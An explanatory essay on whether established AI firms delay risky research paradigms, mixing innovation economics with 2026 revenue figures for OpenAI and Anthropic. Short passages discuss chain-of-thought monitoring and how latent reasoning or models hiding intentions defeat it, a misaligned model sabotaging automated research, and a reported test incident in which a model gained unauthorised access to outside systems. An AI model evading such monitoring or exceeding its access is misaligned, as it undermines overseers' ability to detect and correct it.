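# Do Established AI Firms Pursue or Delay Risky New Research Directions?

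## What is a risky AI paradigm, and which firms are incumbents?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence divide their research between improving the products they already sell and looking for approaches that might replace those products. Suppose a company sells access to a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write software and operate a computer. The company has a fixed amount of money, researchers and time on specialised chips for the year's research. If it uses all of these to improve its current model, it can predict fairly well from past experience that it will get better answers, lower running costs and customers who renew. It could instead use some of them to pursue a different technical approach, which may never work. If the new approach does work, it may make the company's existing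 product obsolete, and it may also be more dangerous.

### Paradigms, incumbents and entrants

A paradigm is a broad technical approach to building AI, and the current one is the large language model that reasons in written text. Some researchers define the current paradigm much more broadly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, defines it by three ideas: more computation and data, learning and search as the means of turning these into capabilities, and algorithms that use both more efficiently. Under that definition, a firm could abandon language models and remain within the paradigm. The narrower definition better suits a question about commercial incentives, because customers pay for particular products rather than for learning and search in general.

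An incumbent is a firm that already earns substantial revenue from the current paradigm, while an entrant has no such revenue to lose. The distinction does not depend on size or age. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 but is clearly an incumbent, while a very large company that sells few AI services and makes its money elsewhere is closer to an entrant. New research companies that exist to pursue other approaches are entrants both by this definition and in the ordinary sense.

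Exploration means research on approaches whose value is unknown, as opposed to improving what already works. In practice the distinction is unclear, because an engineer may change a model's internal design to save a little computation and end up, several versions later, with a rather different kind of system.

Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm (in their wide sense) to last at least until about 2030. They think it has a head start in expertise and capital over any rival, that firms have less reason to fund alternatives while it keeps producing results, and that no mature alternative shows similar promise. They work for an incumbent, so the second of these claims partly describes their own employer. But it also applies to entrants, who can see as well as Google can that language models keep improving. The claim doesn't address whether firms with revenue to lose hold back more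 than firms without it.

### How a language model reasons in writing

A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. To choose each piece, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do before that piece. The model can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results and building on them, much as a person does long multiplication on paper, because each piece it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Developers now train models to write out such steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, standard designs cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without a chain of thought. A person or a second AI system can also read the steps and sometimes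 catch a plan to deceive or cheat before the model acts on it. Monitorability is the extent to which overseers can detect misbehaviour in this way. The written steps are not a transcript of the underlying computation, and the Forum claims only that they often track the model's high-level reasoning.

### Technical risk and hazard

A "risky" research direction can mean one that might not work (technical risk) or one that might work but cause serious harm (hazard). If the research fails, the firm loses the money it spent, but a hazardous success can harm people who had no say in the decision. A direction can have high technical risk and low hazard, or the reverse.

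World models carry high technical risk but no evident extra hazard. A world model here means a system that developers train to predict how an environment will change, for instance what a camera will show after a robot arm pushes a cup. Developers hope that a system that grasps physical cause and effect will plan better than one that has learned mainly from text. They may be right, but a firm that bets on world models is betting against the approach that has worked so far. Predicting physical changes is not obviously dangerous. Shah and colleagues warn that AI agents with bodies could add risk, for example by developing weapons against their developers' wishes, but capable robots would pose that hazard whatever paradigm they came from.

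The worry about latent reasoning is that it makes models harder to oversee. A model that reasons latently carries its intermediate steps as lists of internal numbers, which can hold more than words can but give overseers nothing to read. Such a model need not have worse aims than one that reasons in text, but its developers would be less likely to notice if it did. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a significant drawback of latent designs, at least until researchers can get similar insight by examining a model's internals directly. One route to latent reasoning is recurrent depth, a design that passes internal results through the same layers several times before the next word, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has made the loss of monitorability a practical concern.

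Models that keep learning after release raise a different difficulty. Developers ordinarily test a model after training it and then sell it. If the model goes on learning from its users and its work, it is no longer quite the system that was tested. Shah and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, which they call goal drift. They write that a model that learned powerfully enough from the material in front of it could change its capabilities and tendencies a great deal, which might undo whatever safety its training had given it. They judged the models of early 2025 far too weak at such learning for the danger to be pressing, and left it for future work. That was a judgement about technical risk (such learning does not work well enough yet), and it does not mean the hazard would be low once the learning did work. Continued learning can also help, depending largely on who controls what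 the model learns. The same plan lists further training after deployment among the ways to correct bad behaviour that earlier training missed.

The automation of AI research is nearly the reverse of the world-model case. Its technical risk looks comparatively low, because much of it involves giving existing models more of the work. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. This self-reported figure covers only code, which is one part of research, so it does not show that Claude chose the experiments or understood the results. But the automation clearly works to some extent. The hazard comes from its speed. Shah and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the building, and dangerous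 capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. A misaligned model, meaning one that knowingly acts against its developer's intent, could also sabotage its research. They propose automating safety research as well, but admit that it is hard to predict which kind of research would gain more in the long run. A firm could therefore take on considerable hazard without pursuing a new paradigm, just by improving its existing product.

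### The hazards of the current product

An incumbent that declines to pursue a new approach may say that its present product is safer. This will often be true, but usually because the firm has more experience with that product than with the new approach. Its engineers have seen the product fail in many ways and have built their safeguards around those failures.

Such knowledge does not always transfer to a new paradigm. Shah and colleagues say that if progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of their safety work would lose its relevance, but so would the danger it addresses. If a different paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach from the ground up. A firm that changes paradigm therefore loses the use of part of its safety work as well as part of its product. This is a real reason for caution, but it can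 also discourage firms from studying an approach that might prove easier to control, because a new approach will look worse than the old one until somebody has studied it.

The current product also has hazards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reading a model's chain of thought works best against harms that need long and complex reasoning. It misses harms that a model can cause without much reasoning, and more advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. The company also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion on the first half's revenue alone.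 Not every breach of a usage policy is dangerous, but the figure gives some sense of how much a firm can miss in a product it knows well.

### Research, scale-up and release

Discussions of whether a firm is "pursuing" an approach tend to conflate the decisions to research it, scale it up, and release it.

Research here means small experiments by a small team. It costs little by these companies' standards and mostly reduces technical risk by showing whether the idea works at all. Scaling up means training a large system, which takes chips away from the existing product and may produce new capabilities and new hazards. Releasing the system to customers brings in revenue, but it also exposes the public to any problems the tests missed and lets rivals study the system.

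A firm can pursue research while delaying release, and it can release a technology gradually. For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour expanding the scope of release in stages and fixing problems as they appear. They consider this insufficient for severe harms, because the first problem to appear might be the catastrophe. The firm has to think through those risks before release, and arguably before scale-up too. Anthropic's unauthorised-access incidents happened in testing, so withholding a model from customers does not by itself remove the hazard.

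The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends that developers prefer, all else equal, designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, and that they consider monitorability when choosing algorithms and architectures. A developer could follow this advice fully and still keep a team working on latent reasoning, as long as it did not build its main models that way. The Forum also describes its recommendations as one consideration among many, which other considerations may override.

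The distinction affects how to interpret a firm's record because outsiders mostly see releases. A company that has released nothing new may have explored nothing, or it may have a working prototype that it considers too dangerous to sell or too damaging to its existing sales.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have to protect

Anthropic's revenue figures are now fairly reliable. In October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a public share offering, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and it added third-quarter results in November. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) report the main numbers from the amended filing.

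OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and has confirmed much less. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave one figure in a November interview, reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story. The other figures come from unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

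| Firm | Measure | Amount | Confirmed by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | Yes, in its filing (Mint) |
| Anthropic | Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Yes, in its filing (Mint) |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Yes, in its filing (CNA) |
| Anthropic | Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | Yes, in its filing (Financial Express) |
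| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Yes, by Friar (Hindustan Times) |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | No (Hindustan Times) |
| OpenAI | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | No; it declined to comment (The Straits Times) |
| OpenAI | Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | No (PYMNTS) |

Annualised revenue is a projection, and the *Journal* describes OpenAI's version as active subscriptions plus a year's worth of recent usage. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not say how it calculates the number. Four times OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion, but a projection from the end of a fast-growing quarter will naturally be higher. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter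 revenue is about $68 billion. Anthropic is probably the larger business now, but the two firms have historically counted revenue differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Neither firm made an operating profit in the third quarter, if the OpenAI report is right. They still have revenue to protect, along with the future profit that investors expect from it and their ability to keep raising money. That position can be recent and insecure. Mint's growth rate for 2025 implies that Anthropic took in less than $0.4 billion in 2024, so a firm can go from very little revenue to a great deal in about two years. OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed in October and November, which unnamed people blamed largely on a lukewarm reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2. A firm in that position has an obvious reason to put its researchers on the next version of the product, and evidence that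 the product needs continued work to keep revenue growing.

OpenAI reports more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to stop it from funding a small exploratory team. Existing purchase commitments may constrain OpenAI and Anthropic more. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and the *Journal* puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Chips can train many kinds of model, so these contracts tie the firms to heavy computation more than to language models. An approach that needed far less computation would threaten the value of the contracts as well as the firms' products.

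## Does profit from an existing product slow a firm down?

A firm can lose a product's revenue by replacing the product or by letting a rival replace it. How hard it works on a replacement depends largely on which of these it expects. Economists have written about this choice since the early 1960s, and their three best-known results conflict, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the rival.

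Some invented numbers help to compare the results. An incumbent earns 100 from its old product, and an entrant earns nothing. Either firm would earn 160 in total if it alone owned a new product. These profits are before the cost of research. A firm's stake in the new product is what it would earn with the product minus what it would earn without it. Other things being equal, a firm with a larger stake will pay for more research.

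### The replacement effect

If no rival can develop the new product, developing it raises the incumbent's profit from 100 to 160, a gain of 60. An entrant in the same position would go from nothing to 160. Suppose the research costs 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of working. Before that cost, the entrant's expected gain is 16, so it will go ahead, while the incumbent's is only 6, so it will not. The incumbent may be just as good at research and just as willing to take risks, but it gains less because it already earns 100.

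In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) proved a version of this for inventions that make an existing good cheaper to produce. He compared a monopolist, the only firm able to invent in its market, with an independent inventor who licenses an invention to an industry of many competing firms. The invention lowers the cost of making one unit from c to c′. Before the invention, competition holds the industry's price at c, so the competing firms have no monopoly profit to lose. The inventor charges them a royalty on each unit, which cannot exceed the saving, c − c′, because the firms could go back to the old method.

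If the saving is very large, this limit makes no difference. Say the old method costs $10 a unit, and the new one costs so little that a monopolist using it would choose to charge $8. Nobody using the old method can compete at that price. Economists call such an innovation drastic, meaning that it drives out the old technology. The inventor then collects the full monopoly profit from the new method, P′. The existing monopolist would also collect P′ but lose its current profit, P, so it would gain only P′ − P.

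If the saving is smaller, the inventor earns c − c′ on every unit the competitive industry sells. Arrow showed that the monopolist gains less than c − c′ on each unit it would sell after the invention, and it sells fewer units because it keeps its price higher. So the inventor again has the stronger incentive. The gap is widest for drastic inventions, where it equals the monopolist's entire old profit, or 100 in the example. Economists now call this loss of incentive the replacement effect, a name Gilbert (2006) takes from Jean Tirole in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation.

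Arrow assumed that the monopolist had no rivals in invention and that the inventor could keep others from copying. He also wrote that a temporary monopoly, which does not stop new firms from entering with their own innovations, should count as closer to competition. By that standard neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a monopolist, and the 60 in the example is the least an incumbent would have at stake rather than a good estimate for a real AI firm.

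Arrow's proof also concerns cheaper ways of making the same product, whereas a new product can be sold alongside the old one. Gilbert describes a 1998 model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey in which every customer prefers the new product. An incumbent that owns both can sell the new one to people who will pay a lot and the old one to people who won't. Under some conditions, it gains more from the innovation than an entrant with only the new product would. *Product Innovation Incentives*, another theoretical paper, also finds that Arrow's ranking can reverse for new products. In one of its models, the ranking reverses if and only if the new product is higher quality than the old one.

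If the new product in the example took no sales from the old one, the incumbent would earn 260 in total and gain 160, the same as an entrant. If the new product displaced a share d of the old profit, the incumbent would gain 160 − 100d. The replacement effect is therefore proportional to the share displaced. For products, Gilbert concludes that competition is more likely to give the stronger incentive when rivalry in the old product is intense and when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

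### The efficiency effect

In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens if an entrant can also pursue the innovation. They assumed that one firm will patent the new technology and that it will certainly be the firm that spends the most on research, so the contest works like an auction.

If the entrant won the patent but did not drive the old product out, the two firms would share the market, with the incumbent earning 50 and the entrant 70. The entrant will therefore spend at most 70 to get the patent. The incumbent earns 160 if it wins the patent and 50 if it loses, so it will spend up to 110. It can outbid the entrant by spending a little over 70, leaving it with nearly 90 instead of 50.

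The incumbent has more at stake than the entrant because competition reduces total profit. This is called the efficiency effect. The incumbent would earn 160 alone, but the two firms would earn only 120 between them if they competed. The difference of 40 equals the gap between the incumbent's maximum bid of 110 and the entrant's maximum bid of 70. The effect disappears if the innovation is drastic, because the winner would then earn the full 160 and the loser nothing, so both firms would bid up to 160.

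Gilbert lists several conditions for this pre-emption result, and AI firms meet few of them. The patent must keep everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. No firm holds a patent on reasoning in text or on world models, and an incumbent that reached a new approach first could not count on being its only seller. If an entrant could follow, the incumbent would not keep its 160 and would lose much of its extra incentive.

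The incumbent has more at stake only if the two firms are also unable to make a deal afterwards. Suppose the entrant wins the patent and sells the incumbent exclusive rights for 90. The incumbent then earns 160 − 90 = 70, so losing the contest has cost it 90, the same amount the entrant gained by winning. The loss and the gain are equal at any price the two would accept (between 70 and 110). Acquisitions and licences therefore weaken the case for expecting incumbents to outspend entrants on research, although the incumbent may still end up owning the result.

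Gilbert and Newbery also assumed a single incumbent, but a model with several competing firms fits the AI industry better. An established firm with several competitors has less monopoly profit to defend. Gilbert reports a 1985 result by John Vickers that, in one standard model of such competition, an entrant has the stronger incentive if the cost reduction is small enough.

### Uncertainty about who will succeed

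Research spending gives a firm only a chance of success, and for a new AI paradigm that chance is probably small. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum replaced the auction with a race in which discovery is random. Spending more raises a firm's success rate, h, but doesn't guarantee a win. The probability that the firm has made the discovery by time t is 1 − e^(−ht).

For drastic innovations this favours the entrant. Until someone succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its old profit while the entrant earns nothing. If the incumbent speeds up its research, part of the effect is to end that profit sooner. Gilbert explains that this is Arrow's replacement effect again, in a market where rivals can innovate.

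A simpler version of the point fits the running example. Suppose that if the incumbent does not get the new product, a rival will succeed with probability q and take the whole market. Without the product, the incumbent can expect (1 − q) × 100. Its stake is therefore:

160 − (1 − q)100 = 60 + 100q

With q at zero this is Arrow's 60. With q at one half it is 110, and only if the rival is certain to succeed does it reach the entrant's 160. The research project that cost 10 for one chance in ten of success, which the incumbent turned down earlier, becomes worthwhile once q rises above 0.4. (Reinganum's own model is richer, because each firm chooses its spending in response to the other's.)

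On this account, an incumbent will neglect a new approach while rivals seem unlikely to make it work, then hurry once one of them gets close. Google's delay in releasing a chatbot may be an example. An incumbent would badly underestimate the threat if it considered each rival separately. If ten small companies each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will succeed, which raises the incumbent's stake to about 125.

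*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984), a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, concludes that the incumbent invests less than a challenger and so will patent the innovation less than half the time. Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* extends the argument to a series of innovations, in which each winner holds a temporary monopoly until a challenger replaces it.

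The result is much less reliable if the old product survives. If entry would leave the incumbent 50 and the entrant 70, the incumbent's stake is 60 + 50q, which exceeds the entrant's 70 when q is above 0.2. Gilbert says it is easy to find plausible cases like this in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate, even though discovery is random. Whether existing profit slows a firm down therefore depends on whether the new product would drive out the old one and how likely a rival is to succeed.

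Reinganum's model also assumes that a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, not on earlier work. Other economists have modelled races in which experience counts. Gilbert reports that if discovery is certain once a firm has done enough research, a firm that falls far enough behind may as well give up. But Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations, which keep discovery uncertain, show that the leader may also ease off because of what it already knows, while the follower spends more to catch up. An AI incumbent has a large lead in building language models, but how much of that lead would carry over depends on how different the new paradigm is.

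### What an accident would cost the firm

So far the new product has carried only technical risk. Now suppose it works but adds a 0.2 probability of a serious accident to any hazards the old product already has. The incumbent would lose 300 in business and liability if the accident happened. The entrant would lose only 50, because it has few customers and little money. The expected loss is therefore 0.2 × 300 = 60 for the incumbent and 0.2 × 50 = 10 for the entrant.

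| Situation | Incumbent's stake | Entrant's stake | Incumbent's stake with accident risk | Entrant's stake with accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 60 | 160 | 0 | 150 |
| Drastic, rival has an even chance | 110 | 160 | 50 | 150 |
| Drastic, rival certain to succeed | 160 | 160 | 100 | 150 |
| Old product survives, entry certain | 110 | 70 | 50 | 60 |

In the drastic case, the incumbent's stake falls to 100q. With no rival, it has no reason to pursue the new product, and even if it were certain to lose its market, its stake would be smaller than the entrant's 150. The accident also gives the entrant the larger stake in the case that had favoured the incumbent, where the old product survives, although only by 60 to 50. An incumbent that would have outspent the entrant on a safe innovation may therefore spend less than the entrant on a dangerous one.

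These numbers come from treating research and release as one decision. An incumbent could finish the research and hold the product back until it was safer or a rival was close to releasing something similar. The cost of an accident should therefore delay release more than it delays research.

Part of the difference between 300 and 50 comes from limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose what they have put into it but do not owe its debts. If a company with assets of 50 does 300 of damage, its victims can collect only 50 and the company goes bankrupt. The owners' loss is the smaller of the damage and the assets, but they keep all the profit if nothing goes wrong. A small firm can therefore take a gamble that would be foolish for a large one, even if its managers are just as careful and estimate the danger the same way. The rest of the difference would exist under any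 legal rule, because an entrant has fewer customers to lose.

Limited liability protects a firm's owners like an insurance policy, but at the victims' expense. Arrow discussed how insurance weakens the incentive to prevent losses, though he didn't apply his theory to AI accidents or limited liability. Fire insurance gives owners less reason to prevent fires, so insurers limit cover to the value of the goods. Medical insurers often make customers pay part of the bill for the same reason. Insurers can write such terms into a contract, but most of the people an AI accident might hurt have no contract with the developer.

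The figure of 50 may be too low for an entrant that has already succeeded, because it has profits that victims could claim. Suppose the accident came late enough to cost it the whole 160 as well. Its expected loss would be 0.2 × 210 = 42, and its stake would be 118. That is still more than the incumbent's 100q can ever be, but the gap is much smaller. A firm will probably become less willing to take risks as it acquires something to lose, and Anthropic's growth suggests that this can happen quickly. Limited liability also protects the large firm, but only in a much bigger accident, and most of the harm from such an accident would fall on outsiders.

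### Do new AI models displace old revenue?

The replacement effect depends on the share of old profit that a new product displaces. The most direct evidence for AI comes from *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of language models. Fradkin collected daily usage data from 11 January to 11 April 2025, covering 249 models after he removed old ones and merged duplicates. He picked three releases and checked whether use of likely competitors fell as customers adopted the new model.

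When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly dropped. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competing models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta, so the new model had mostly replaced Anthropic's own older one. By contrast, use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon overtook that of every model he compared it with, including Google's own Gemini 1.5 Flash, and none of them lost usage at the same time. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, with no obvious loss to other models. Fradkin interprets the two Google releases as having expanded the market.

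He also found that popular applications used several models at once, which he calls multi-homing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers at $3 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding test. If a better and cheaper rival doesn't drive a product out, the innovation is not drastic. That would put AI releases closer to the case in which the old product survives.

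The evidence is thin, though. OpenRouter handled perhaps $200,000 of business a day by April 2025, mostly for programming and for chatting with fictional characters, and it had no data on people who use ChatGPT directly. Fradkin had to assume that no other event shifted demand at the time of each release, and that the release did not bring people to OpenRouter. The second assumption is doubtful for the Google models, since a customer who moved from another service to try Gemini on OpenRouter would look like market expansion. Total usage on the site also grew about fivefold in the three months, so a new release could have taken customers a competing model would otherwise have gained, even if the competing model's usage did not visibly fall. OpenRouter first offered a free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with limits on use, and Fradkin wanted more data before judging the model's long-run effect.

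A later paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), covers more of the market by adding data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It confirms that customers want different things from different models, but most firms concentrated their use on one model, which suggests that they try several and then settle. It also finds frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them, so an incumbent in such a market should expect a fairly high q.

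They also estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10% and leaves total spending almost unchanged. If that held over a longer period, a new approach that only made the same capability cheaper would take most of its revenue from existing products, however much it increased usage. *State of AI* (2026), a study made with OpenRouter, describes demand as even less sensitive to price, with many customers willing to pay more for quality or reliability. That gives an incumbent some protection against cheap entrants, but it also means customers would pay for a new paradigm that was clearly better.

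By 2026, market growth was hard to separate from displacement. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), use of the four leading laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, but their share of total usage fell from 64% to 23%. The laboratories clearly kept their existing business on the site, but they may have lost a good deal of growth. Measuring that loss would require knowing what they would have earned without the new competition, which usage figures can't show. The figures also count tokens, not revenue, and many of those tokens go to very cheap models.

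Old models also stay in use for a while after better ones appear. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of services that run open-weight models (trained models that their developers publish for others to run), found customers using older and newer versions side by side. According to the paper, a snapshot like this can't prove that customers are slow to switch.

All of these releases were new language models, so they show something about how customers move between versions but very little about whether customers would abandon language models for a different paradigm. The Claude case shows that Anthropic will replace its own product with the next version of it. Several rivals were releasing better models every few months, so Anthropic would probably have lost many of those customers by waiting.

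### Managers, habits and investors

All three models treat a firm as a single decision-maker that calculates its expected profit, but a large company has many decision-makers, whose interests can differ from the company's. *Coopting Disruption*, Lemley and Wansley's legal study of the largest technology companies, draws on the business scholar Clayton Christensen to explain why a manager may resist a project that would benefit the company. Middle managers build their careers on pleasing existing customers, and a new product for different customers may not help their careers. Engineers with an unusual idea often have to persuade these managers before senior executives hear of it. In the example, even if the incumbent's stake were 160, middle managers could reject the project before it reached an executive who would have seen its value.

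Lemley and Wansley wrote about Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, all of which are over twenty years old. Their argument probably applies less to Anthropic, which has had less time to build up layers of management. But habit can develop in a young company too. A firm that has spent years on language models will have hired people who are good at them, and it will judge progress by tests on which those models do well. Christensen's disruptive products usually start out worse than existing ones by standard measures, as the first phone cameras did, and a new AI paradigm may well do the same. A firm could then spend a lot on the new approach and still give up too early, a problem that would not be visible from its research budget alone.

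Large firms also have advantages that the three results leave out. Lemley and Wansley list cheaper capital, existing customers and the ability to use one discovery in many products. Arrow suggested that a large corporation could insure itself by running many research projects, each small compared with its revenue. Such a firm can bear technical risk better than a start-up, whatever its stake in a particular product.

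OpenAI and Anthropic apparently made no profit from their existing products in the third quarter of 2026, so their value depends on what investors think they will earn later. Suppose investors would cut their valuation of the incumbent from 100 to 70 if they decided it had nothing new coming. Even with no rival, the incumbent would then have 90 to gain from the new product, compared with 60 in Arrow's case. Investors who pay for growth can therefore push an incumbent towards exploration.

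Financial deadlines can also push a firm towards the next version of its current product. Lemley and Wansley point out that public companies have to report results every quarter and defend their spending to analysts, and that start-ups usually need new money every one to two years. These deadlines favour work on a better language model, which is likely to be ready sooner than a new paradigm that may take years to work.

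## Which firms choose long-shot research?

Two firms with the same research budget can take different amounts of technical risk. One may spend it all on a slightly better language model, and the other on a design that will probably fail. Arrow, Gilbert and Newbery, and Reinganum asked how much a firm would spend on an innovation. Other economists have held the budget fixed and asked which projects the firm would choose.

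Whether a firm chooses long-shot research depends on how the market rewards the results. Suppose a safe project is certain to add 1 point to a product's quality, while a long shot has a one-in-three chance of adding 3 points and otherwise adds nothing. Both add 1 point on average, but the long shot's results have a higher variance. If revenue rose in proportion to quality, a firm that cared only about its average profit would have no reason to prefer either.

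If the firm with the best product takes the whole market, a firm that finishes just behind its rival earns nothing, the same as if it had finished far behind. It may therefore lose very little if a long shot fails, and it may win the whole market if the long shot succeeds. This can make a firm prefer the long shot to safer research, even though the long shot improves its product no more on average.

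Fradkin found that popular applications used several language models at once, so an AI firm can still earn something with the second-best model. This weakens the incentive to gamble on long-shot research, but the incentive would return if a new paradigm completely replaced existing products.

### Do competing firms take too much technical risk?

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) compares the projects that two competing firms would choose with those that would be best for society. In its model, the firm with the better result receives the full value of that result, and the other firm gets nothing. Society also uses only the better result, so variance has some value for society as well as for the firms.

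In one of their examples, each firm has a project that can produce any quality from 4 to 5, all equally likely. One firm can switch to a project with a range of 3 to 6 and the same average. The switch raises the expected quality of the better product from 4.67 to 4.89, a gain to society of 0.22. But the firm that switches gains 0.28, because it also takes 0.06 from its rival. If the riskier project cost 0.25 more, the firm would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

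The firm takes this money by beating its rival's best results, so the bias towards risk depends on the rival being reasonably likely to produce such results. If f(x) is the probability density of the rival's results at quality x, the bias is guaranteed when x·f(x) rises with x, as it does in the example. The bias may disappear if the density falls too steeply as quality increases.

Other models also make the answer depend on the shape of the distribution, so there is no general rule that competition produces too many long shots. *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* (De Meza and Klette, 1986) showed that if invention times are distributed symmetrically, a winner-take-all race is at least as risky as society would want. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) found that the gap between private and social risk depends on how much the firms dislike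 risk and on skewness (whether the unusually good results lie further from the average than the unusually bad ones).

Too many long shots can also delay a solution. Suzuki (2010) points out that if every competitor tries a risky method and all of them fail, nobody will have worked on the dependable one. Some prize schemes that put less pressure on competitors can correct this.

### Leaders and laggards

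The firms in these models start even, but an incumbent usually starts ahead. Suppose a leader is 2 points ahead of a laggard, and each can choose one project before customers decide. The projects are the same as before. The firm with the better product wins the whole prize, and the firms split it if they tie.

The laggard cannot win with the safe project, because it would reach only 1 point and the leader already has 2. Its only hope is the long shot. The leader's chance of winning then depends on its own choice:

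| Leader's project | Leader's chance of winning | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| A different, independent long shot | 7/9 | 2/9 |
| The same long shot as the laggard | 1 | 0 |

If the leader chooses the safe project, it reaches 3 points. The laggard's long shot succeeds one time in three, which produces a tie at 3. The table counts a tie as half a win for each firm, so the leader wins with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. If the leader takes an independent long shot instead, it loses when its own project fails and the laggard's works, which happens with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Its chance of winning is then 7/9, which is lower than with the safe project, even though both projects add the same number of points on average.

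Economists have found this pattern in much longer races. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In Anderson and Cabral's (2004) model, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, firms' choices change the variance of the race but not its average direction. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which models a two-stage innovation, also finds that a follower is more likely to take the riskier path.

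The chance that a long shot will pay off can keep a lagging firm in the race. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a race in which a follower that is not too far behind keeps competing because one risky move might let it catch up. If the variance of that move shrinks to zero, even a tiny lead makes the follower give up. An entrant with no realistic chance of building a better language model than Anthropic's may therefore still have a reason to do AI research, as long as it works on something else.

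An incumbent can be either a leader or a laggard. One that has fallen behind another incumbent has a laggard's reason to gamble, but the replacement effect gives it a reason not to. A firm's position in the current paradigm may also be a poor guide to its position in a new one, where it could start level with everyone else.

### Copying a rival's project as insurance

The leader does best by backing the same long shot as the laggard. If the project works, both firms gain 3 points, and if it fails, neither gains any, so the leader stays 2 points ahead either way. Funding the long shot can therefore make sense even if the leader doesn't believe it is better than the safe project. A large AI company may have a team working on world models only to protect itself in case a rival succeeds with them.

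Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, develops this idea in a model where each firm repeatedly chooses between two research paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together. His example is two laboratories testing ceramics for use in superconductors, where success depends on the material rather than the laboratory. He keeps the two firms' total profit constant, which rules out the efficiency effect as an explanation.

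When the paths are equally promising and the leader is far enough ahead, the leader wants to choose the same path as the laggard, while the laggard wants to choose a different one. Neither can see the other's choice in advance, so both choose at random. In the points example, a leader guessing between two equally good long shots will match the laggard half the time and win with probability 8/9 overall, compared with 5/6 from the safe project. With four long shots, guessing is no better for the leader than playing safe, and with more than four it is worse. A leader therefore benefits from information about a rival's research even if it learns nothing about how to do that research.

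If one path is slightly better, the laggard will more often choose the worse one. It accepts a lower chance of success because success on the leader's path wouldn't help it catch up. In the points example, a laggard that joined the leader's long shot would never win, but one that chose a different project with a one-in-ten chance of success would win about 7% of the time (1/10 × 2/3). The leader is then more often on the better path, so its advantage tends to grow. If one path is much better, both firms take it. An entrant's bet on an unusual approach is only weak evidence that the approach is promising, because the entrant may have picked it partly for being unusual.

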